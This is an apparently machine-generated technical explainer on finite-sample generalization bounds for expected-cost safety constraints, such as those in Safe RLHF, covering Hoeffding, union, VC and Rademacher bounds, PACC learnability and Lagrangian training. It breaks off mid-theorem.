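# Finite-sample generalization bounds for expected-cost constraints

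## Expected-cost constraints and what a finite sample can say about them

An expected-cost constraint limits how much of something unwanted a machine-learning model may produce on average. For instance, a chatbot may have to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a set level. That average covers every input the chatbot could receive, weighted by how often each one occurs, so developers cannot compute it exactly. Instead, they average over a finite sample of inputs and train until the sample average is low enough. A finite-sample generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how far the true average can exceed the sample average.

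Bounds of this kind come from statistical learning theory, which for most of its history dealt with minimizing a single quantity, such as a classifier's error rate. A constraint is stricter than an objective because it must be met. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that a classifier that has to be fair is useless if it misses the fairness requirement, however accurate it is.

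### The constrained problem

Call the model a policy, written π. Given an input x, it produces an output y, usually with some randomness. A reward r(x, y) scores how useful the output is and a cost C(x, y) scores how harmful it is. The problem is then:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ c

E denotes the average over inputs from a fixed distribution and over the policy's random outputs, and c is the threshold. The developer has only N sampled inputs.

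Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this problem to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce answers that get higher scores from a second model, which is trained on human judgments. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge answers separately for helpfulness and harm, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost model outputs a number for each prompt and response, positive if it rates the response harmful and negative if it rates it harmless. During fine-tuning, the language model generates two responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score both. A Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost, rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

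They ran three rounds of this, starting from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The share of answers on their evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same problem but adds to the reward a penalty for departing from the original model.

Four quantities recur in everything that follows. The *expected cost* J(π) is the average in the constraint. The *training cost* Ĵ(π) is the average cost of the same policy on the N training inputs. The *violation* is the amount by which J(π) exceeds c, and the *generalization gap* is J(π) − Ĵ(π). They fit together in one line:

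J(π) − c = (Ĵ(π) − c) + (J(π) − Ĵ(π))

Training can push the first bracket to zero or below, because the developer can measure it. The second bracket is the gap, and the developer cannot see it. With a threshold of 0.10, a training cost of 0.08 and an expected cost of 0.13, the policy looks safe by 0.02 and is in violation by 0.03. (Cost here means whatever score the cost model gives. Whether that score tracks real harm is a separate problem.)

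### Which prompts, and which responses

The training cost is random for two reasons: a different draw would have produced different prompts, and the policy could have given different responses to the same prompts. Write m(x) for the policy's average cost on prompt x over all the responses it might give, and v(x) for the variance of the cost around that average. For a fixed policy, with N independent prompts and K independent responses to each, the variance of the training cost is

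( Var[m(x)] + E[v(x)] / K ) / N

Sampling K responses per prompt divides only the response part of the variance by K. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split for benchmark scores and gives an example that applies directly here. Suppose each cost is 0 or 1, and m(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Then the prompt part is 1/12 and the response part is 1/6. Going from one response per prompt to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. Adding responses can never cut it by more than two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of prompts with one response each. If the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, extra responses don't reduce the variance.

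Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, noise from responses usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over responses helps a lot. This finding may not carry over to a threshold on a single policy's cost, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels in the difference between two models but remains in the cost of one policy.

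N must therefore be the number of prompts. Six hundred prompts with two responses each give 600 independent observations, not 1,200, and Miller warns that treating all the answers as independent gives wrong error bars. Even the number of prompts can overstate the number of independent observations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined test sets of 100 mathematics problems generated from templates. When every problem came from a different template, the average score varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. Attack prompts that all rework one successful trick would have the same lack of independence.

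### A bound for one policy, fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a policy before seeing any of the N prompts, and suppose every cost lies between 0 and 1. Let Zᵢ be the policy's average cost over its K responses to prompt i. The Zᵢ are independent, each has mean J(π), and their average is Ĵ(π). Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how often an average like this lands far from its mean. In the notation of MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, set the deviation of the sum to t = Nε and every range to 1, and the result is

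P( J(π) − Ĵ(π) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any s > 0, the gap is at least ε exactly when exp(s·Σ(J(π) − Zᵢ)) is at least exp(sNε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of the first exponential divided by exp(sNε). Because the prompts are independent, that mean is a product of N factors, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because each Zᵢ lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(−sNε + Ns²/8). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²).

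Call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the prompts,

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

Solving for N instead gives N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 599.1, so 600 prompts suffice. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the figure is the same whether the policy has ten parameters or a trillion.

The boundedness assumption matters in practice because the Safe RLHF cost score has no fixed upper or lower limit. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in their first round and at −3 in the next two. If a developer clips the score to a range of width R, the number of prompts needed for the same ε grows by a factor of R², so a range from −10 to 10 turns 600 prompts into about 240,000. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) passes the output of its cost model through a sigmoid,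 which keeps scores between 0 and 1 and makes the simple calculation valid. The sigmoid also changes the constraint, because averaging the transformed scores can rank two policies differently from averaging the raw ones.

### Reading ε and δ

ε is a tolerance on the average cost, in the units of the cost. If a cost of 1 means a harmful answer and 0 a harmless one, then ε = 0.05 leaves room for 50,000 more harmful answers per million than the sample suggested. A developer who wants the expected cost below 0.10 with that tolerance has to see a cost of 0.05 or less on the sample.

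δ is the chance of an unrepresentative draw, what Sutherland (2025) calls in lecture notes a "ridiculously unlikely training set". It is not the share of answers that may be harmful. It refers to the procedure: if many developers each drew 600 prompts and applied the bound to a policy fixed beforehand, at most 5% of them would get a false statement. The two numbers also have very different prices. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 600 prompts to about 1,400, while cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it to about 15,000.

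Learning theorists call a guarantee probably approximately correct (PAC) if it holds up to an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Chamon and Ribeiro defined a constrained version, PACC, in which an algorithm given enough samples returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that is within ε of the best achievable objective and exceeds no threshold by more than ε. For a threshold c, this definition permits an expected cost of up to c + ε, so anyone who needs the expected cost to stay within c has to train against a lower threshold.

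One assumption behind all of this is that new inputs come from the distribution that produced the sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption for its own guarantee and notes that it can fail when harmful prompts that were rare in training become common, or when users rephrase them to escape detection. In Safe RLHF, the researchers constructed the distribution themselves by mixing safety-related and ordinary prompts, and they adjusted the mix before each round. The mix can have a large effect on expected cost. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 0.02 on ordinary prompts and 0.60 on attacks. Its expected cost is 0.049 if attacks make up 5% of the prompts and 0.194 if they make up 30%, so the same policy meets a threshold of 0.10 under the first mix and exceeds it under the second.

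The other assumption is that an average is the right thing to limit. Dai and colleagues started with a stricter requirement, that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most 0. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead and added an adjustable margin to make harmful responses rarer. Pandit and colleagues also say that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that limiting the cost of every response would make the optimization brittle.

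How many harmful answers a limit on expected cost permits depends on the cost scale. When costs are 0 or 1, the expected cost is the fraction of harmful answers. On an open-ended score, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. For example, ninety responses at −3 and ten at +20 average −0.7, which meets a threshold of 0 even though one answer in ten is harmful. Even with a margin below the threshold, the guarantee can be weak. If no score falls below −10, an average of −3 guarantees only that at most 70% of the scores are positive. In practice the fraction may be far smaller, as the 2.45% in Safe RLHF suggests, but that evidence comes from measuring the fraction, not from the constraint.

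### Why a bound on the combined objective is not enough

Many training methods add the cost to the loss with some weight λ and minimize the total. Classical learning theory covers that total like any other objective. However, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) notes that such results guarantee generalization for the sum of the objective and its penalty, not for the requirement that the penalty represents.

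For example, suppose loss and cost both lie between 0 and 1, λ = 1, and the threshold is 0.10. A policy has a loss of 0.40 and a cost of 0.10 on the sample, and a loss of 0.10 and a cost of 0.40 on the full distribution. The total is 0.50 in both cases, so it generalizes perfectly, but the expected cost is four times the threshold. Because the loss cannot be negative, a total of 0.50 implies that the cost is at most 0.50, which is too loose to show that the threshold is met. A larger λ tightens this limit but lets the penalty dominate training.

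Pandit and colleagues use a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. They prove that if the penalty's fixed weight is large enough relative to the range of the reward, the optimal policy violates the threshold by at most a chosen amount. The theorem assumes exact expectations, but in training the penalty switches off when the *estimated* cost drops below the threshold. The penalty still doesn't account for the gap between estimated and true expected cost, so the cost needs its own generalization bound.

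### Choosing the policy on the same prompts

Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite-sample bound on expected cost for a policy fixed in advance, but a trained policy is chosen using the data. Chan (2020) states in lecture notes that the inequality is invalid when the hypothesis is chosen after looking at the data.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each of which gives a harmful answer to exactly half of all prompts, and their failures are independent of one another. A developer tests all of them on the same ten prompts. Any one policy chosen before the test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten harmless answers, which is below the 0.7% upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality for a gap of 0.5 with N = 10. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets a perfect score is about 62%. A developer who keeps the policy with the lowest training cost will therefore usually end up with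 a training cost of 0 and an expected cost of 0.5, even though the inequality is correct for each policy separately. MLweb's *My first error bound (and why it is useless)* explains that most samples give a good estimate for any one function, but which samples do so differs from function to function, and the developer has only one sample.

Adding training prompts does not solve this problem if the set of candidate policies is rich enough. A policy could store the 600 training prompts, refuse each of them, and answer every other prompt harmfully. Its training cost would be 0 and its expected cost close to 1. A random sample would almost never match a list of prompts written down in advance. This policy's list matches because it was copied from the sample, and a language model with billions of parameters can store such a list.

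Safe RLHF reuses its prompts during training. Dai and colleagues made three passes over them in each of the first two rounds and four in the last. The policy generates new responses on every pass, which renews the noise from the responses, but the prompts stay the same. Safe RLHF updates its multiplier using a running average of recent costs, which combines scores from a series of slightly different policies that each already depend on the prompts. Chittepu and colleagues describe this reuse as a multiple-comparisons problem that leads to overconfidence, and note that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

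One main repair is to make the bound hold for every policy that training could have returned, so it does not matter which one training returned. The other is to test the finished policy on prompts that were not used in training, so the policy is fixed independently of them.

Covering every possible policy makes ε larger, and ε can grow until the bound is *vacuous*, meaning no better than what was known without data. If costs lie between 0 and 1, any upper bound of 1 or more on the expected cost is vacuous. Even the bound for a fixed policy is vacuous with only one prompt, since the formula gives ε = 1.22 at δ = 0.05. Chamon and colleagues point out the same effect in their definition of constrained learning, where every policy satisfies a tolerance on the objective as large as the range of the loss. A vacuous bound does not show that the policy breaks its threshold, because the true gap may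 well be tiny. A bound can also be too loose to be useful without being vacuous, as when a developer's threshold is 0.10 and the proof shows only that the expected cost is at most 0.9.

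## Theorems that hold for every policy in a class at once

A uniform convergence bound holds at once for every policy in the policy class Π, the set of policies that training could have returned. The developer must fix Π before drawing the prompts, but the choice of a policy within Π can depend on the prompts in any way. The bound therefore still holds after several passes over the same data, as in Safe RLHF, or after picking the best of several training runs, provided that Π contains every policy those runs could have produced.

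### A finite number of policies

Suppose that Π contains a finite number of policies, |Π|, and that costs lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each policy has a probability of at most exp(−2Nε²) of a generalization gap of ε or more. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which is the union bound. Adding up over the class gives

P( some π in Π has J(π) − Ĵ(π) ≥ ε ) ≤ |Π| · exp(−2Nε²)

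Call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the prompts, every policy in Π satisfies

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

This bound differs from the bound for one policy only by the term ln|Π|. For a million policies, that term is 13.8, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 require 3,363 prompts, compared with 600 for a single policy fixed in advance. Doubling the number of policies adds only 139 prompts at this ε, and a billion policies require about 4,700.

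The bound also holds in the two cases where the simpler one failed. In the first, with 1,000 policies and ten prompts, ε is 0.70. A developer who finds a policy with a training cost of 0 can conclude only that its expected cost is at most 0.70, which is true, since its expected cost is 0.5. The second case is the policy that memorizes its training prompts. Suppose there are a million possible prompts and Π contains one policy for every list of 600 prompts to refuse. Then ln|Π| is about 5,050, and 600 training prompts give ε = 2.05. This bound is vacuous, as it should be, because the class contains a policy with a training cost of 0 and an expected cost close to 1.

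The union bound is loose when policies resemble each other. It adds up the failure probabilities as if no two policies failed on the same sample, but two policies that answer almost every prompt alike will fail on almost the same samples. A million near-copies of one policy are hardly more likely to produce a failure than the original alone, yet ln|Π| is the same as for a million unrelated policies. If the policies' parameters are real numbers, |Π| is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A better bound has to depend on how varied the policies are.

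### Infinite classes

When each cost is 0 or 1, a policy produces a string of N zeros and ones on N prompts, and policies with the same string have the same training cost. Even an infinite class produces at most 2^N different strings on those prompts. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of prompts on which the class can produce every possible string.

For example, suppose every prompt has a risk score, and each policy refuses the prompts that score above some cutoff and gives a harmful answer to the rest. For a single prompt, the cost can be 0 or 1, depending on the cutoff. For two prompts with different scores, no cutoff refuses the less risky prompt and answers the riskier one, so one of the four possible cost strings is missing and the VC dimension is 1. On N prompts with different scores, this class produces N + 1 strings, which is far fewer than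 2^N when N is large. In general, once N exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of strings grows at most like a polynomial of degree d in N.

That makes a union bound over strings possible. There is one complication, which is that the expected cost also depends on prompts outside the sample. The proof deals with it by imagining a second sample of N prompts as a stand-in for the distribution and counting strings on all 2N. Chamon and colleagues use a bound of this type, with costs between 0 and B and ζ for the largest gap in the class:

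ζ = B · √( [ 1 + ln( 4(2N)^d / δ ) ] / N )

The term d·ln(2N) replaces ln|Π| inside the logarithm. For costs on a continuous scale, d is defined by the strings of yes-or-no answers to whether each cost exceeds some level b. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing ζ to 0.05 takes about 5,900 prompts if d = 1 and about 48,000 if d = 10.

Their alternative formula uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Flip a fair coin for every prompt and record +1 or −1. Then search the class for the policy whose costs match the coin flips best, meaning the one with the highest average of (flip × cost) over the N prompts. The Rademacher complexity R_N is this highest average, averaged in turn over all coin flips and all samples. The bound is

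ζ = 2B · R_N + B · √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

If the class contains a single policy, or a million exact copies of one, the coin flips average out, so R_N is 0 and the formula reduces to the Hoeffding bound for one policy. If the class can produce every string of zeros and ones, some policy in it has a cost of 1 exactly where the coin came up +1, so R_N is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous however many prompts there are. Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of prompts, while the VC dimension depends on the worst possible sample, so the Rademacher bound can be much smaller when the actual prompts are easy.

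Both formulas treat the cost as a function of the data. A policy that samples its responses fits this description if the random seed counts as part of the input. A harder problem is that neither formula gives a useful number for a language model with billions of parameters.

### From uniform convergence to a constraint

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in Π satisfies J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + ζ, where J is the expected cost and Ĵ is the training cost. When this bound holds, a policy with a training cost of at most c has an expected cost of at most c + ζ. Requiring a training cost of at most c − ζ therefore ensures that the expected cost meets the constraint threshold c.

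This argument doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. The loss can be non-convex, and the optimizer can stop far from the best solution. A badly trained policy gets the same guarantee as the best one if its training cost is low enough.

No policy can meet the tightened threshold c − ζ if ζ is larger than c, because no training cost is below 0. For a million policies and a threshold of 0.10, this happens with 840 prompts or fewer, so even zero cost on all 840 prompts does not establish that a policy's expected cost is within 0.10.

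Tightening also costs reward, because it excludes policies that would have been acceptable. Let V(c) be the highest expected reward that any policy in Π achieves with an expected cost of at most c. Suppose that ζ limits the gap in both directions, which changes the numbers only slightly. Then any policy with an expected cost of at most c − 2ζ has a training cost of at most c − ζ and remains available. Suppose also that the average reward on the sample is within ζᵣ of the expected reward for every policy. If training picks the policy with the highest sample reward among those that meet c − ζ, its expected reward is at least

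V(c − 2ζ) − 2ζᵣ

The 2ζᵣ term appears because the estimated reward can be up to ζᵣ too low for the better policy and up to ζᵣ too high for the chosen one. This term shrinks as the sample grows. The difference between V(c) and V(c − 2ζ) is less predictable and can range from almost nothing to most of the reward.

If Π contains random mixtures of policies, the reward lost by tightening the threshold from c to c − 2ζ can be bounded. Let s be the Slater margin, the distance from the threshold c down to the expected cost of the safest available policy. Replacing the best policy that meets c with the safest one on a random fraction 2ζ/s of prompts gives a mixture with an expected cost of at most c − 2ζ. The mixture loses at most a fraction 2ζ/s of the range of the reward. With ζ = 0.01 and s = 0.08, this bound is a quarter of the range. With s = 0.02 it is the whole range, so it no longer helps.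 The developer does not know s in advance, because it depends on the distribution of prompts.

### Neyman–Pearson classification

Statisticians proved a constrained theorem of this kind well before anyone applied it to neural networks. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the goal is to miss as few cases as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a level α. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) gives tumor diagnosis as one example, where α limits the fraction of healthy patients sent for unnecessary treatment or further screening. The false-alarm rate is an expected cost because it is the average, over healthy patients only, of a cost that is 1 if the classifier flags the patient and 0 otherwise.

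Neyman and Pearson's 1933 lemma identifies the best test when both distributions are known. Scott and Nowak write that Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel (2002) were apparently the first to study the theory when only samples are available. Their rule minimizes the sample miss rate subject to a sample false-alarm rate of at most α + ε/2, which loosens the threshold from α by ε/2.

The rule allows a sample false-alarm rate of up to α + ε/2, rather than α, so that it can come close to h*, the best classifier whose true false-alarm rate is at most α. If the sample false-alarm rate is within ε/2 of the true one for every classifier in the class, then h* has a sample rate of at most α + ε/2, and the rule cannot exclude it. The rule therefore returns a classifier whose sample miss rate is no higher than that of h*. If sample miss rates are also within ε/2 of the true ones, the returned classifier's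 true miss rate is at most ε higher than that of h*. Its true false-alarm rate is at most (α + ε/2) + ε/2 = α + ε, which is ε/2 higher than the bound would be with a threshold of α.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the bound. Scott and Nowak work out a case with a class of VC dimension 1, half of the examples from each group, a tolerance of 0.2 on both error rates, and a success probability of at least 0.8. The 2002 theorem for randomly drawn examples requires 2,887,079 examples, and Scott and Nowak's own theorem requires 97,104. If the classifiers are rounded so that only 65,536 remain, the union bound for finite classes requires 1,409. Most of the difference comes from the large constants in the VC inequality, which Scott and Nowak consider too loose for most practical settings. Any model on a computer has a finite number of bits, so in principle the union bound always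 applies.

They also show how far one may have to tighten α to keep the *average* false-alarm rate over all possible training samples below a fixed level. With 256 classifiers and 1,000 healthy examples, keeping that average below 0.2 means running the rule with α = 0.043. The rule then loosens the threshold by ε/2, so the classifier may raise false alarms on about 12% of the healthy examples in the sample.

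For most classes, no learning rule can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√N across all distributions. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, prove that, for any learning rule, there are distributions on which its expected excess miss rate is at least of order √(d/n), where n is the number of examples from the group in which misses occur. This lower bound matches the known upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. It applies to every class containing two classifiers that each flag a point the other does not and that both leave some third point unflagged. This includes every class of VC dimension 3 or more. Very simple classes, such as a single adjustable cutoff, can achieve a rate of d/n or even no loss at all. The lower bound concerns the worst distribution, so a particular problem may be much easier.

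### PACC learnability and the theorem of 2020

Chamon and Ribeiro extended this kind of result from false alarms to any bounded loss and any fixed number of constraints. In the notation used here, PACC learnability requires, for every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[r] ≥ V(c) − ε  and  J(π) ≤ c + ε

Their learning rule, empirical constrained risk minimization (ECRM), returns the policy with the highest reward on the sample among those with Ĵ(π) ≤ c. It neither tightens nor loosens the threshold.

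Their first theorem covers bounded losses and a class of VC dimension d. If the number of samples is at least a constant times

( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²

then, according to the theorem, every solution of ECRM meets both requirements. Because the constant is unspecified, the formula gives a scaling law and not an actual number of prompts. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and doubling d at most doubles the number. Learning without constraints scales in the same way, and Chamon and Ribeiro concluded that constrained learning is as hard as unconstrained learning, with any class that is learnable in one sense also learnable in the other. One reviewer of Chamon and Ribeiro's paper for the NeurIPS conference asked in which precise sense the two are equivalent. This was a good question.

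ECRM returns a policy that meets the cost limit c on the sample, so by uniform convergence its expected cost is at most c + ζ. This satisfies the theorem's requirement on cost. The theorem's error is in its requirement on reward.

Suppose Π contains only two chatbots. The first is useful, with an expected reward of 0.8 and an expected cost of exactly 0.10. The second refuses everything, so its reward and cost are both 0. With a threshold of 0.10, the useful chatbot is the right choice. But its training cost exceeds 0.10 on nearly half of random samples, and ECRM then returns the chatbot that refuses everything. A larger sample makes the excess smaller but hardly changes how often it occurs, so ECRM still loses 0.8 of reward almost half the time.

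Chamon and colleagues, whose authors include both Chamon and Ribeiro, constructed an example in which ECRM fails every time. It has two models, written θ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0), and an objective to minimize. The expected loss is 1/16 for (1, 1) and 1/8 for (1, 0). There are two constraints, and both involve a random number τ that is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2:

E[ −θ₁ + τθ₂ ] ≤ −1  and  E[ θ₂ − τθ₁ ] ≤ 1

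Since τ averages to 0 over the whole distribution, these reduce to θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. Both models satisfy them, so (1, 1) is the solution.

On a sample, the average of τ is some number τ̄ that is almost never exactly 0. Put (1, 1) into the sample constraints. The first becomes τ̄ ≤ 0 and the second becomes τ̄ ≥ 0. Whichever sign τ̄ has, one of them rules the model out. The other model, (1, 0), meets both constraints for any value of τ̄. ECRM therefore returns (1, 0) with probability 1, whatever the sample size, and its loss is twice the optimum. Without constraints, ordinary minimization of the sample loss would find (1, 1) with a probability that approaches 1. (Chamon and colleagues put the loss of optimality at 3/8, but the two values they give differ by 1/16.)

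The failure is certain in this example because the constraints use the same draws of τ and both models meet the first constraint with equality, which makes the Slater margin 0. With separate draws, (1, 1) would remain feasible a quarter of the time. But a positive margin is not enough to prevent failure, as the example of the two chatbots shows. Refusing everything leaves a margin of 0.10 there, but no policy in between has nearly the same reward as the useful chatbot and a slightly lower cost.

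The model that ECRM returns in this example, (1, 0), satisfies both constraints in expectation. Only near-optimality fails.

In their 2020 proof, Chamon and Ribeiro wrongly treat near-optimality as an immediate consequence of uniform convergence. Uniform convergence shows that sample rewards are close to expected rewards for every policy, but ECRM compares only the policies that meet the constraint on the sample, and the best policy may not be among them. If the threshold is strict enough, there may be no policy that meets it on the sample, even though some do in expectation, and then ECRM returns nothing.

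### What is left of the equivalence

Cannon and colleagues' loosened threshold fixes this. If training requires only Ĵ(π) ≤ c + ζ, the best policy stays in the comparison, the expected reward is at least V(c) − 2ζᵣ, and the expected cost is at most c + 2ζ. Under the 2020 definition, then, a class with uniform convergence is still PACC learnable for constraints on averages, but the claim that ECRM is the rule that learns it is false. This matters for later work such as *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), which uses the equivalence as a key step towards its own guarantees.

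The repair does not help a developer who needs the expected cost to be at most c with no tolerance. That requires tightening the constraint, which would exclude the useful chatbot whose expected cost is exactly 0.10. For any sample size, some expected costs exceed 0.10 by too little to be reliably distinguished from it, so no rule can both guarantee the threshold and always find the best policy that meets it.

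The definition of near-optimality has also changed since 2020. Chamon and colleagues require the expected reward to be no more than ε above or below V(c). Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Everywhere Learning* and call the earlier, one-sided definition weaker. A policy that slightly violates the threshold can fail the two-sided requirement because it may earn far more reward than any policy that complies.

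Under the two-sided definition, the equivalence fails even for the two chatbots, although choosing between two candidates is among the easiest problems in ordinary learning. If the useful chatbot has an expected cost of exactly 0.10, V(c) is 0.8 and the algorithm must return it. If its expected cost is even slightly above 0.10, V(c) is 0 and the algorithm must return the one that refuses everything. The excess can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is enough to get both cases right.

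I think the one-sided version is more relevant for safety, since nobody is worse off when a policy within ε of the threshold turns out to be unusually helpful. Boero and colleagues want the second side because it certifies that learning converges to the true constrained optimum. They study constraints that must hold at almost every input, and find that uniform convergence is not enough to give these constraints a rate that covers all distributions. The 2020 theorem also covered such constraints.

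Chamon and colleagues weakened the definition in another way. A class is *near*-PACC learnable if the reward is within ε + ε₀ of the optimum, where ε₀ is a fixed error that doesn't shrink with more data, and the expected cost is still within ε of the threshold. They proved this kind of guarantee for training with Lagrange multipliers, assuming a positive Slater margin and a sufficiently rich class. More recent theorems still get their guarantee on cost from uniform convergence. In *AL-CoLe* (2025), for instance, the violation is at most ζ, while the error in the objective also grows with the size of the multipliers. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) likewise assumes a finite VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, and its bound grows with the problem's sensitivity to its constraints.

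Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, object to calling such results distribution-free because the estimates depend on the Slater margin, which is a property of the distribution. A theorem that assumes a certain margin holds only for distributions that provide it, even if it is worded as if it held for all of them. Their objection applies to guarantees on Lagrangian training and to the loss of reward calculated above, but not to the two-line argument from Ĵ(π) ≤ c − ζ to J(π) ≤ c, which needs no margin. There, the margin affects only whether any policy with such a low training cost exists and how much reward it gives up.

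### Several constraints, and constraints on rare subgroups

Each of m constraints has its own training cost and its own chance of an unrepresentative sample. Another union bound covers all of them by applying the bound to each constraint separately, with δ/m in place of δ. For a class of a million policies with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, ten constraints on the same prompts raise the requirement from 3,363 prompts to 3,823, and a hundred raise it to 4,284. Chamon and colleagues describe the effect as often negligible. It would become serious only if the number of constraints grew exponentially with the sample size.

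A constraint on a rare subgroup requires much more data. Developers may want to limit the subgroup's average cost separately because a limit on the overall average offers a small group little protection. For example, if 1% of prompts come from children and every answer to them is harmful, this adds only 0.01 to the overall expected cost, and the policy may still meet a threshold of 0.10.

The N in that bound is the number of prompts from children, about 100 out of 10,000. For a class of a million policies, ζ is 0.029 for the overall constraint and 0.29 for the constraint on children. A threshold of 0.10 can't be tightened by 0.29, so the sample cannot support any guarantee at that threshold for children. Reducing their ζ to 0.05 would take 3,363 prompts from children, or about 336,000 prompts overall.

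Collecting prompts directly from the subgroup is usually cheaper. This is legitimate because the constraint concerns only the average within the group, so the group's share of the sample doesn't matter. The extra prompts must be typical of the group, so prompts that red-teamers wrote while imagining a child would not qualify.

If the developer instead draws prompts at random, the size of the subgroup's sample is random. Cannon and colleagues fixed the tolerance in advance, so their theorem required knowing how common each group is. Scott and Nowak calculate the tolerance from the number of examples drawn from each group. Because their bound holds for every possible count, it also holds for a random one. The gain is largest when one group is much more common than the other. With 99.9% of examples in one group and a tolerance of 0.2, Scott and Nowak's theorem requires about 23,000 times fewer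 examples than Cannon and colleagues' 2002 theorem.

Splitting a sample into many groups increases ζ both because each group has fewer prompts and because there are more constraints, but the smaller sample size has a much larger effect. With a million policies, dividing 10,000 prompts evenly among 20 groups and putting a constraint on each raises ζ from 0.029 for the undivided sample to 0.14 for each group. Reducing the sample to 500 prompts would by itself raise ζ to 0.13.

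## Theorems for models trained with Lagrange multipliers

ECRM returns the best policy among those that meet every threshold on the sample, but for a neural network that policy is usually impractical to find. Gradient descent can lower a single loss, but there is no straightforward way to keep a network within the thresholds. Chamon and colleagues point out that finding even one policy that meets them can be hard. Practitioners instead alternate between updating the model and updating the Lagrange multipliers, as in Safe RLHF.

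Uniform convergence still keeps the expected cost of any policy that training produces at most ζ above its training cost. But alternating updates may leave the training cost above the threshold and give up more reward than necessary.

### One round of dual ascent

The theorems in this area minimize a loss, so let F(π) be the expected loss of a policy, for example one minus its expected reward, and let F̂(π) be the average loss on the sample. With m constraints, the *empirical Lagrangian* is

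L̂(π, λ) = F̂(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Ĵᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

where each multiplier λᵢ is at least 0. For fixed multipliers, minimizing L̂ over Π is ordinary training with a penalty. Call the minimum d̂(λ). The *empirical dual problem* is to find the multipliers that make d̂(λ) as large as possible, and D̂* is the value they reach. If a policy meets every threshold on the sample, its penalty terms are zero or negative, so D̂* is never higher than the sample loss that ECRM would achieve.

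Dual ascent solves this problem in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Train the model with the current multipliers until L̂ is within some ρ of its minimum.
2. Measure the training cost Ĵᵢ of the resulting model for each constraint.
3. Replace each λᵢ with λᵢ + η(Ĵᵢ − cᵢ), or with 0 if that is negative, where η is a step size.

Even for a neural network, every local maximum in the search over multipliers is a global maximum. For any fixed policy, L̂ is affine in the multipliers, and a minimum of affine functions is concave.

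For example, suppose that Π contains only two chatbots, that the threshold is 0.10, and that there is no sampling error. The useful chatbot has a loss of 0.2 and a cost of 0.30. The other refuses everything, so its loss is 1 and its cost is 0. Training starts at λ = 2.5 with η = 1. The Lagrangian is 0.70 for the useful chatbot and 0.75 for the one that refuses, so training returns the useful one. Its cost is 0.20 above the threshold, so λ rises to 2.7. Now the refusing chatbot has the lower Lagrangian, 0.73 against 0.74, so training returns it and λ falls to 2.6. From then on, training cycles indefinitely through one round with the useful chatbot and two with the refusing one.

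The best multiplier is 8/3, where the two Lagrangians are equal and the dual value is 0.73. But only the refusing chatbot meets the threshold, so the lowest achievable loss is 1. The difference of 0.27 is the *duality gap*. The dual value is the loss of a mixture that sends a random third of prompts to the useful chatbot and the rest to the refusing one. This mixture has a cost of exactly 0.10, but Π does not contain it.

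### The dual theorem

Chamon and colleagues proved that the dual problem gives nearly the right answer when Π is rich enough to come close to such mixtures. Let P* be the lowest expected loss of any policy in Π that meets every threshold in expectation. Under the conditions below, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ, some minimizer π̂ of the empirical Lagrangian at the best multipliers satisfies

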